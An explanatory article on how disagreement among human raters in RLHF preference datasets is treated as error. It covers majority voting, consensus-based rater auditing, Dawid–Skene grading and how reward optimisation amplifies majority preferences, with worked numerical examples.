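# How rater disagreement is mistaken for low quality in preference data

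## How preference labels are collected and how quality control treats dissent

Preference data are human judgments of language models' answers. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use these judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that moves a model towards the kind of answer people preferred. The people who judge are called raters, annotators or labelers. Most are contractors whom developers find through data-work companies.

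Raters often disagree. One of them may have misread an answer or clicked without reading, in which case the developer is right to discard the label, but raters who have both read carefully may also want different things from an answer. The two cases look alike in a table of labels. The usual quality checks compare a rater with other raters or with the developer's own staff, so a rater with an unusual but settled opinion can fail the same test as an inattentive one. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, trace this treatment to language research, where for decades researchers assumed that each item had one correct "gold" label and counted departures from it as noise.

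### From two answers to a reward score

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer gives a numbered list of considerations in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate disagreement over length. Four raters judge each pair in MultiPref, but for simplicity, suppose there are three, and two pick the long answer (A) while one picks the short answer (B).

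The developer now has to turn the three labels into training data. Zhang and colleagues describe majority vote as the standard method. It records that A beat B and discards the third rater's label. The alternative is to keep every label as a separate training example, two for A and one for B.

From such records the developer trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their two scores. In symbols:

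P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probabilities.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). With all three necklace labels in the data, the total penalty is lowest when the formula gives A a two-thirds chance of being chosen, which corresponds to a score lead of ln 2, or about 0.69. A majority vote leaves only one label, and the penalty for that pair keeps falling as A's lead grows. Only the other pairs in the dataset, which the same model also has to fit, limit the lead.

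A two-thirds preference for answer A could mean that every rater picks A two times out of three, as people might when the answers are close and they are partly guessing. It could also mean that two-thirds of raters always pick A and the rest never do. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the answers the same scores in both cases.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version on which much later work builds, used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields six to 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The language model then answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the researchers adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a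 penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Raters take no part in this loop. If the reward model scores the long necklace answer above the short one, the language model learns to write long answers for everyone who asks such a question, including people who would have agreed with the third rater.

Practice has since varied. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what five companies had published about six families of models. He found that several later projects skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs, and that model-generated data increasingly replace human data. Some datasets also collect scores instead of choices. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had raters score each answer in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities.

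### Measuring agreement

Developers judge the quality of labels largely by how often raters agree. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who flip coins agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this. Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers A | 45 | 15 |
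| Rater 1 prefers B | 5 | 35 |

Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs. Rater 1 prefers A in 60 pairs and Rater 2 in 50, so if they chose independently, they would still agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

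For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so 0 against 4 counts sixteen times as much as 0 against 1. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea and also works with more than two raters and with missing data. Wang and colleagues chose weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 because few of the roughly 1,000 raters had scored the same sets of items.

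Kappa does not show whether raters disagree because of a consistent difference in taste or because of random mistakes. In the table, Rater 1 prefers A in 15 of the 20 disagreements. If A is always the longer answer, Rater 1 probably likes more detail. If the disagreements had split ten and ten, as random mistakes tend to, kappa would still have been 0.60.

### Error, viewpoint and ambiguity

Xu and colleagues distinguish legitimate variation between people from annotation errors, which have an invalid cause such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. The examples that Zhang and colleagues drew from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show why preference data also need a distinction between variation caused by the rater and variation caused by the prompt.

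One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One answer gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A rater who prefers that answer has most likely missed the mistake and would change the rating once someone pointed it out. Here, an error means a rating that the same person would withdraw after a careful second look.

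The necklace pair is different because a rater who likes short answers can look again carefully and still prefer the short one. That preference is a viewpoint, meaning a stable taste, interpretation of the task or set of values that leads to consistent ratings which others may not share. A fondness for bullet points is a viewpoint, and so is the belief that a chatbot should refuse to list acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet, another prompt that split MultiPref's raters. A settled idea of what "helpful" means is also a viewpoint. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable.

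Another prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer introduces itself as a database server and describes its strengths. The other prints the program's command line and waits for input. Both fit the prompt's wording, and raters who split over them may have the same tastes but have guessed differently at what the user wanted. Such disagreements are not sharply separate from differences in viewpoint, since a user who had added "in two sentences" would have settled the necklace case as well. A workable test for telling them apart is whether the raters disagree about what the user asked for or about what makes a good answer to it.

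Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. Better training and a second look reduce errors, and clearer prompts or guidelines reduce ambiguity. A difference in viewpoint can't be fixed this way, so someone has to decide whose preference the model should follow. Errors were a factor in only a minority of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified by hand. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a further case from survey research, the non-attitude. A rater with no opinion on necklaces, for example, still has to choose a response, and the resulting label reflects neither an error nor a viewpoint.

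### Screening raters

Screening raters can remove dissent before data collection begins. When OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues labeled a set of prompts and answers for sensitive content and measured how closely each candidate's labels matched theirs. They also had candidates rank several answers by overall quality and compared the rankings with their own. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement on each test. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The resulting team had about 40 raters.

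The researchers wanted raters who were alert to harm and to the preferences of different groups. Comparing candidates' labels with staff labels is a sensible test of whether they can spot threats or abuse. It works less well for rankings of overall quality, because a candidate who valued brevity more than OpenAI's researchers did would lose points just as a careless candidate would. The level of agreement required of candidates was also high by the researchers' own standard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), a paper from an earlier OpenAI project that collected comparisons of summaries, reports that researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, although this is a rough comparison because the task was different.

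There is no sign that the screening test produced a more uniform team. Raters who passed it agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that Ouyang and colleagues hired from the same vendors without screening agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may not have judged comparable material, so the gap doesn't prove that screening lowers agreement. It does suggest that choosing raters who agree with the researchers doesn't necessarily make them agree more with one another.

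*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement among raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening. NVIDIA's vendor applied the first throughout the HelpSteer2 project, removing the work of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or whose agreement with others was consistently low. This is consensus-based auditing, which measures a rater's reliability by how often the rater matches the group.

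Not every developer has worked this way. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Chalkidis, did not select workers for their 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues "based on agreement or other direct measures of label quality". They hoped for diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd. Meta's approach to Llama 2, as it described it in 2023, was somewhere in between. Meta tested candidates on their alignment with its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics, but those tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers.

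### Dropping contested items

HelpSteer2 is the best-documented case of filtering by item. Three raters scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it, and Wang and colleagues then kept only the three sets of ratings that agreed most. Suppose the first three raters give 4, 4 and 1, and the two extra raters give 3 and 1. The procedure keeps 4, 4 and 3, which raises the average from 2.6 to about 3.7. It discards the other two raters' scores whether those raters were careless or had a different idea of what is helpful.

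Finally, the researchers removed every pair in which the remaining scores for either answer still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, they and their vendor excluded roughly half of all annotations. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection, 0.706 after a round of improvements, and 0.791 after the final filter.

Part of that rise came from removing real misunderstandings. The researchers clarified their guidelines as they went, for instance on how to judge helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. Part of it came from keeping only the three closest of five ratings, which raises agreement whatever the reason for the spread. The published figures do not separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that differences can also come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", so they set the threshold at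 two points.

The original release left out the contested samples and the individual ratings. Zhang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on HelpSteer2, later published the individual annotations with the contested samples restored, and reported a kappa of 0.389. They studied preferences inferred from the difference between two scores, so this figure is not strictly comparable with 0.791. Still, the first release would have given readers a very different impression of how much the raters agreed.

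Test sets go through the same filter. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for reward models that handle text, images, video and audio. Three raters judged each pair of answers against a written criterion. The researchers discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the raters reached no consensus. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, which they call substantial agreement, but do not say whether they computed it before or after removing the 15%.

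The alpha of 0.701 describes how well people agree on the task only if it was computed before the contested items were removed. If it was computed afterwards, it covers only the items on which the raters had already reached consensus, and "consensus" must have meant less than unanimity, since alpha would otherwise be 1. An explicit criterion for each item leaves less room for taste than a general question about helpfulness does, so more of the disagreement here may have been error. The raters were also a narrow group of three doctoral students in computer science. Whatever caused the disagreement, a benchmark without contested items cannot be used to measure how a reward model behaves on them.

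Milder forms of the practice are common. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, yet about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's training set were still tagged "ambiguous". Anthropic did not screen raters for agreement in 2022, but it did leave out every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest grade of preference. That rule removes near-ties as judged by one person rather than disagreements between people. It may also discard useful data, since Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include than to omit.

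### Majority vote

When contested items pass the filters, aggregation usually removes the remaining disagreement. In support of majority voting, Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with the researchers rose from 72% with a single label to 77% with the most common label among three raters.

That test measures agreement with the researchers' own preferences, so the gain shows that the majority is closer to the researchers, not that the minority was mistaken. If each of three raters independently matched the researchers 72% of the time, the majority would match them about 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The actual figure was 77%, which suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same items, and voting cannot remove a disagreement that most raters share. Those comparisons may have been harder, the researchers' choices may have been unusual, or the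 raters may have shared a preference that the researchers lacked.

Many datasets have only one rater per item, so any disagreement goes unrecorded. Xu and colleagues note that major public preference datasets either use a single rater or reduce several ratings to one consensus label.

### The case for the controls

Quality control is still justified, because some raters click through at speed, let a program or chatbot answer for them, or misread the guidelines, and their labels carry no information about anyone's preference. Wang and colleagues wrote that early trials convinced them that agreement between raters was crucial for training, since noisy labels can confuse a model about what earns a higher score. They had raters score the two answers to a prompt one after the other, partly to discourage "slipshod" work. Their reward model led a standard leaderboard in June 2024, although that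 result doesn't show how much the filtering contributed compared with the other things they did well.

Developers and their vendors also have little to check a label against except other labels. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran one of the first experiments with preference training for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they acknowledged that their questions had no unambiguous correct answer, especially when the two texts were similar, and that low agreement complicated quality control for their vendor, Scale AI.

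Training needs a target. A standard reward model outputs one score per answer, and the language model has to give some answer when a user asks about necklaces. If two of three raters prefer the long answer, giving it satisfies more of them than giving the short one. The main objection to majority vote is that it discards the margin, so a 2–1 split is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote.

Even critics of current practice favor excluding some raters and labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that averaging recovers the signal when the criterion is well defined, the raters hold stable views and the interface captures those views faithfully. They recommend fixing the task or screening the rater when answers to unambiguous questions are illogical, and excluding or down-weighting labels that reflect non-attitudes. But they would check a rater's answers against the same rater's answers to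 repeated or reworded questions, whereas consensus-based auditing checks them against other people's. Both methods should catch careless raters, but consensus-based auditing also fails consistent dissenters.

### What developers disclose about their raters

Outsiders can't easily tell how the largest developers now handle dissent. Chalkidis checked the published documents of each model family for answers to ten questions, including how the developer chose and prepared its raters and whether it filtered their labels. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had given detailed answers, and only in early projects. OpenAI described its screening test and published a demographic survey that 19 of its raters answered. Anthropic published similar demographics. Meta described its tests but didn't give the number or background of its raters. Chalkidis found that such information "substantially declined or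 stopped" in later releases. Google and Alibaba had never disclosed anything about how they selected raters for Gemma and Qwen.

Xu and colleagues summarize this finding by saying that reporting on raters' backgrounds and training nearly stopped after 2022. That date fits for backgrounds but is slightly early for screening, because Meta described its tests in July 2023. Chalkidis suggests reasons besides commercial secrecy: developers have turned their attention to reasoning and agents, may have had little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on model-generated data.

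System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, still gave few details about raters in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It discusses fair pay and safe workplaces for these workers but gives no headcount, backgrounds, screening criteria or agreement rates. In an August 2026 document on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI lists information from "human trainers and researchers" among its training data and mentions rigorous filtering for quality, but does not say whether disagreement counts against a label. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, does not mention human raters. A separate summary that OpenAI prepared for that model under the European Union's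 AI Act lists "human-generated text" as a category of training data.

Academic researchers now report some details of their annotation work more often. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) compares research papers on language technology from 2018–2021 with those from 2022–2025. The share that gave the total number of annotators rose from 49.5% to 68.4%, and the share that reported training for annotators rose from 12.9% to 21.0%. But the share that stated how many annotators judged each item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%, and without that number a reader cannot tell whether anyone had the chance to disagree.

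## Mathematical analysis: when a dissenter looks like a careless rater

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a consensus-based method for estimating each observer's error rate from patient records, where observers may record different answers to the same question and nobody knows which is right. The method is now a standard tool for crowdsourced labels, and its mathematics shows when a careful rater with a minority viewpoint will get a lower grade than a careless one.

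### How the Dawid–Skene model grades raters

The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. For preference data, this label is "A is better" or "B is better". Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each possible true label. A perfect rater always gives the true label, and a rater who flips a coin gives it half the time.

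If the developer knew the true labels, grading the raters would be a matter of counting. If the developer knew how reliable the raters were, finding the most probable label would be a matter of weighing their votes. Since neither is known, the procedure alternates between the two. It starts with a guess at the labels, usually each item's vote shares, and estimates the raters' confusion matrices as if that guess were right:

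θₘ(j | k) = (sum of P(item i is k) over the items that rater m labeled j) / (sum of P(item i is k) over all items that rater m labeled)

Here θₘ(j | k) is the chance that rater m answers j when the true label is k. The procedure then uses these reliabilities to update the probability of each label:

P(item i is k) ∝ πₖ × ∏ₘ θₘ(rater m's label for item i | k)

πₖ is the estimated share of items whose true label is k, and the product runs over everyone who rated the item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out both steps, which together form the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm. The procedure repeats them until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure".

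A simpler version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model, gives each rater a single accuracy p. If both labels are equally common, the label update is a weighted vote in which each rater's vote has weight ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.94 at 95% accuracy, 1.39 at 80%, 0.41 at 60%, and 0 at 50%.

Developers can also use the output to audit raters. According to *CROWDLAB* (2022), the conventional quality score is a rater's chance of giving the true label, averaged over the possible labels. But the method estimates the "true label" from the raters' votes, which is why *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls it "a popularity contest for labels".

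Judging raters by how often they agree with others works well if each item has one true label and, given that label, raters make mistakes independently of one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies independence as the model's key assumption. If ten people independently try to read blurred numbers, those who often match the others probably have better eyesight. Differences in viewpoint break both assumptions, because there is no single true label and people who share a viewpoint depart from the majority on the same items.

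### A worked example with ten raters

Suppose ten raters each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. On 60 pairs, everyone who reads carefully prefers the same answer. On the other 40, the choice depends on a matter of taste, such as length, and the raters split seven to three, with the same three in the minority each time. Assume for now that nobody makes a mistake.

The one-coin procedure starts from the vote shares, which give the majority's answer a probability of 70% on each contested pair. A majority rater is then right on an expected 60 + 40 × 0.7 = 88 pairs, and a dissenter on 60 + 40 × 0.3 = 72. When the procedure reweights the votes by these accuracies, the odds in favor of the majority's answer on a contested pair become (0.88/0.12)⁷ × (0.28/0.72)³, or about 67,000 to 1. In the next round, the estimated accuracy is almost 100% for majority raters and 60% for dissenters.

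Now suppose one of the seven majority raters carelessly picks the wrong answer on a random fifth of all pairs. At least six of the ten raters still choose the majority's answer on every contested pair, so the consensus stays the same. The careless rater matches it on 80% of pairs, while a careful dissenter matches it on 60%. The careless rater's vote therefore gets more than three times the weight of a dissenter's (1.39 against 0.41). If the developer removes everyone below 70% agreement with the consensus, the careless rater stays in the pool and all three dissenters are removed.

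Removing the three dissenters makes no label more accurate, but it raises agreement, which would seem to confirm that the decision was right. If raters make no slips, any two of the original ten agree on all the uncontested pairs. On a contested pair, 24 of the 45 possible pairings of raters agree, 21 within the majority and three among the dissenters. Overall agreement is therefore 60% + 40% × 24/45, or about 81%. Without the dissenters, it is 100%.

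More generally, under these conditions a careful dissenter gets a lower grade than a careless majority rater whenever the share of contested items exceeds the careless rater's error rate. The audit would therefore mostly flag careless people on arithmetic problems with few contested items, but it could mostly flag people with unusual tastes on open-ended requests for advice.

Grading the raters only on the 60 uncontested pairs reverses the ranking, with the dissenters scoring 100% and the careless rater 80%. But those pairs can be hard to identify. A 7–3 split is easy to see with ten labels per pair, but many datasets have only three or four. Three raters drawn at random from these ten would agree unanimously on 30% of the contested pairs, so about 12 of the 40 would look uncontested. It is safer to use items with a demonstrable answer, such as the HelpSteer2 prompt that one model answered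 with the wrong algorithm. These would test whether a rater reads carefully without also testing whether the rater likes long answers.

The original data also show that the three dissenters depart from the consensus together more often than chance would predict. If they were independently wrong 40% of the time, all three would do so on about 6% of pairs (0.4³), but in the example they do so on 40%. A developer who looked for such clusters would find this one, but the standard score hides it because it is calculated separately for each rater.

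Some extensions account for item difficulty. In GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, a rater's chance of being right depends on both the rater's ability and how easy the item is. This can soften the penalty for dissent on contested items, but GLAD still treats them as hard questions with one right answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, similarly notes that this whole family of methods attributes disagreement to unreliable raters rather than ambiguous items.

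### The same failure in real and simulated ratings

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran the Dawid–Skene procedure on DICES-990 and DICES-350, two datasets in which raters had marked items as safe or unsafe. Each item in DICES-350 had more than 100 raters. Although the raters often disagreed, the procedure assigned its chosen label a probability above 99% for 92% of items in DICES-990 and 98% in DICES-350.

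The procedure also gave the raters lopsided grades, estimating that they recognized a truly unsafe item 78–83% of the time but a truly safe one only 50–61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli interprets this as a sign that the procedure scored legitimate disagreement as incompetence. That is plausible, but these data can't confirm it, since nobody knows how many of the minority labels were mistakes. Kohli also acknowledges that the comparison used the raw vote shares as its target, which penalizes any method designed to find a single truth. The data were safety ratings of single items, not choices between two answers.

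Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers know each rater's true opinion. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, each with a personal rate of random answering. The raters labelled 500 items, with five labels per item. As the groups were made to differ on more items, Dawid–Skene, majority voting and three related methods still recovered the majority's opinion but recovered the minority's less and less accurately.

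The estimates of rater competence were also less accurate. For MACE, a model derived from Dawid–Skene that estimates how often each rater answers at random, the correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.58. NUTMEG, the researchers' own method, reached 0.81 by allowing each group its own true label. Ivey and colleagues found no significant difference in these correlations between the majority and the minority, but a method could still underrate minority raters. If it lowered every minority rater's score by the same amount, the correlation within the minority would not change.

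NUTMEG requires each rater's group as input, and it assumes that everyone in a group who is trying would give the same answer. It also needs enough labels from the smaller group. In a simulation where the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's opinion with 92% accuracy. At 10%, the method would have needed more than 15 labels per item. On real ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's output predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on the other methods' output, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think the raters' disagreements about offensiveness may not have followed the demographic lines used to group them.

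A rater's viewpoint can also make them look more reliable than they are. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that a partisan with predictable ratings will appear reliable in any model that equates consistency with quality.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

All these methods require a record of who gave which label. Without it, nobody can tell error from viewpoint, however many labels there are, because a 70/30 split looks the same whether everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 30% of the time, or 30% of raters firmly prefer B.

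Knowing which rater gave each label makes it possible to distinguish error from a difference in viewpoint. For example, 30% of raters might dissent on each of two pairs that raise the same question, such as two choices between a long and a short answer. If the dissent comes from independent error, each rater has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of dissenting on both pairs. If it comes from viewpoint, the same 30% of raters dissent on both.

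Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, formalized this argument as a set of theorems and added the possibility that some raters have no preference but the form requires a choice. They assumed that these raters in effect flip a fair coin. A 70/30 split could then come from 40% of raters who prefer A and 60% who have no preference. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

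| What produces the 70/30 split | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives different answers on two like pairs | One rater picks B both times | Raters who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but slips 30% of the time | 42% | 42% | 9% | 0% |
| 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B | 42% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 40% firmly prefer A and 60% have no preference | 42% | 30% | 15% | 60% |

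Anonymous labels provide only the first column of percentages, which is the same in every row. Saravanan and colleagues proved that if two explanations produce the same anonymous labels, any statistical test for choosing between them will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

They also proved that two changes to data collection are enough to solve the problem in their model. One is to ask the same rater again. Subtracting the disagreement within raters from the disagreement between raters leaves the persistent disagreement, which is 0 points in the first row, 42 in the second and 12 in the third. The other is to offer a "no preference" option. A developer may need both because persistent disagreement can occur even when nobody prefers B, as in the third row, where some raters have an opinion and others don't.

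The theorem assumes that a rater's repeated answers are independent, apart from the rater's stable opinion. But a rater who remembers an earlier slip and repeats it will seem to hold a viewpoint. So will one who has misunderstood the guidelines from the start, although that rater would withdraw the ratings on seeing the mistake. Saravanan and colleagues accept that not all persistent disagreement deserves to be preserved.

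The method also needs a lot of data if a developer applies it to one item at a time. In simulations, the researchers tried to decide whether each item called for removing noise, personalizing the answer or asking the raters again. They used 512 anonymous labels per item, with up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 labels that allowed abstention. Anonymous labels alone did little better than guessing, but adding the other two kinds of data reliably identified the right treatment. Under their formal guarantee, with the values from the simulation, classifying a single item with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 repeat pairs. No ordinary preference dataset has close to either amount of data per item, so a developer would have to pool many similar items and assume that a rater's viewpoint carries over from one to the next.

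### From a split to a score

If the developer keeps all ten labels on a contested pair, the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the 70/30 split exactly. It does so when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

After a majority vote, as with the necklace pair, the label itself does not limit A's lead. The penalty falls from 0.36 at a lead of 0.85 to 0.05 at a lead of 3 and 0.007 at a lead of 5. The number of raters who preferred B does not affect how far the lead grows.

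Even with all the labels, a lead of zero could mean that raters find the two answers equally good, or that half of them love A and hate B while the other half feel the opposite. In the second case, either answer will disappoint half the users.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a reward model trained on aggregated preferences cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. This claim is too strong if the developer keeps every label, because full agreement then produces a large reward gap between the two responses and an even split produces none. It is closer to the truth if the developer keeps only the majority vote, which discards the margin.

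### How optimization enlarges a small lead

The language model's training then acts on the score. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, the best possible result of this training has the form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the starting model's. For two answers A and B, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). The table assumes the starting model is equally likely to give either answer.

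| Raters' split | Lead of A over B | Odds of A over B at β = 1 | Odds of A over B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

At β = 1, the model gives the two answers in the same proportions as the raters chose them. Setting β = 0.1 raises the original 7-to-3 odds to the tenth power, making them about 4,800 to 1. The language model then almost never writes the answer that 30% of raters prefer, even though the reward model represents their preference accurately. Keeping all the labels hardly matters to users at a 70/30 split, because they would barely notice the difference between odds of 4,800 to 1 and several billion to 1. It does make a difference near an even split, where 51/49 becomes only 60/40.

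These figures describe the end point of the optimization, and real training may stop well before it. The starting model also matters. If it favors B by nine to one, then even at β = 1 the trained model will give A only 21% of the time, although 70% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues often found one answer favored this heavily when they drew two answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, perhaps because the answers differed in length. They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which training leaves a minority's preferences with virtually no influence.

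To fix this, they replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model's answers would match the proportions in the reward model. In their experiments, this reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But matching the proportions is a good goal only if the split reflects viewpoints. If 30% of raters choose a wrong algorithm because they missed the mistake, a model that matches them will give users the wrong algorithm 30% of the time. A developer therefore has to know where the dissent came from to choose a training method, just as in the audit.

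### What a pooled reward model ranks first

Pooling raters with different viewpoints can also change the order of the scores when a prompt has more than two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer.

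The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer and is trained with a mild penalty on large scores. None of these conditions holds exactly for real reward models, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't predict every ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if hidden context only adds noise, independently and in the same way for every answer, the ranking will match the raters' average utility (how much an answer is worth to them), apart from some unusual kinds of noise. In that case, treating disagreement as noise leaves the order correct. A viewpoint differs from this kind of noise because it raises the value of some answers and lowers the value of others.

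Their main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Leaving the grant out makes the answer slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, but leaving it out has the higher Borda count, because a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not by how much.

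Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known way of training a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. One of their examples has three equally common types of user, who value summaries of different lengths as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
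|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, yet it comes first in the Borda count. It wins only 50.3% of comparisons with either of the others if each type chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but two-thirds if users always choose the summary they value more, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' model. The distortion is therefore larger when people choose consistently, as raters with firm viewpoints do.

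The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer compares. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of rater value answer A at 6 and 3 and answer B at 1 and 9. B has the higher average (5 against 4.5) and narrowly wins the direct comparison. The developer then adds a third answer, which both types value at 2. A beats this answer more reliably than B does, so A moves into first place, even though both types still value A and B as they did before.

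To see how often this might happen with real opinions, the researchers used a formula to estimate scores from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. These results may not carry over to chatbot data, because the scores were calculated from survey answers.

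### Whether better data can recover the average

Shirali and colleagues propose the average reward across user types as the target for a model that has to serve everyone. They argue that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten points to all of one type's scores changes none of its choices, but it could change which type counts as worst off, so a rule that favors the worst-off type would depend on an arbitrary number. The average doesn't have this problem, but using it means treating consistency as strength of feeling. In the Bradley–Terry model, a type that almost always picks the long summary has a large difference in score, whether its members care deeply or merely find the choice easy.

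Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the raters' average reward, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed for raters who always pick the answer they value more. Shirali and colleagues proved a more general version for raters whose probability of choosing an answer varies smoothly with the difference in score. In one of their proofs, they dilute a group of raters with people who have no preference. If the original raters' preferences become ten times as strong and nine times as many indifferent people join them, the average reward stays the same, but 90% of the labels are now coin flips. With more dilution, the labels become almost indistinguishable from those of a population with no preferences.

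If developers know which pairs of labels came from the same person, they can estimate how much raters differ and partly correct DPO for those differences, even if they know nothing else about each person. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favored a compromise with a lower average reward than the alternatives on either side. The corrected version moved towards the better answers.

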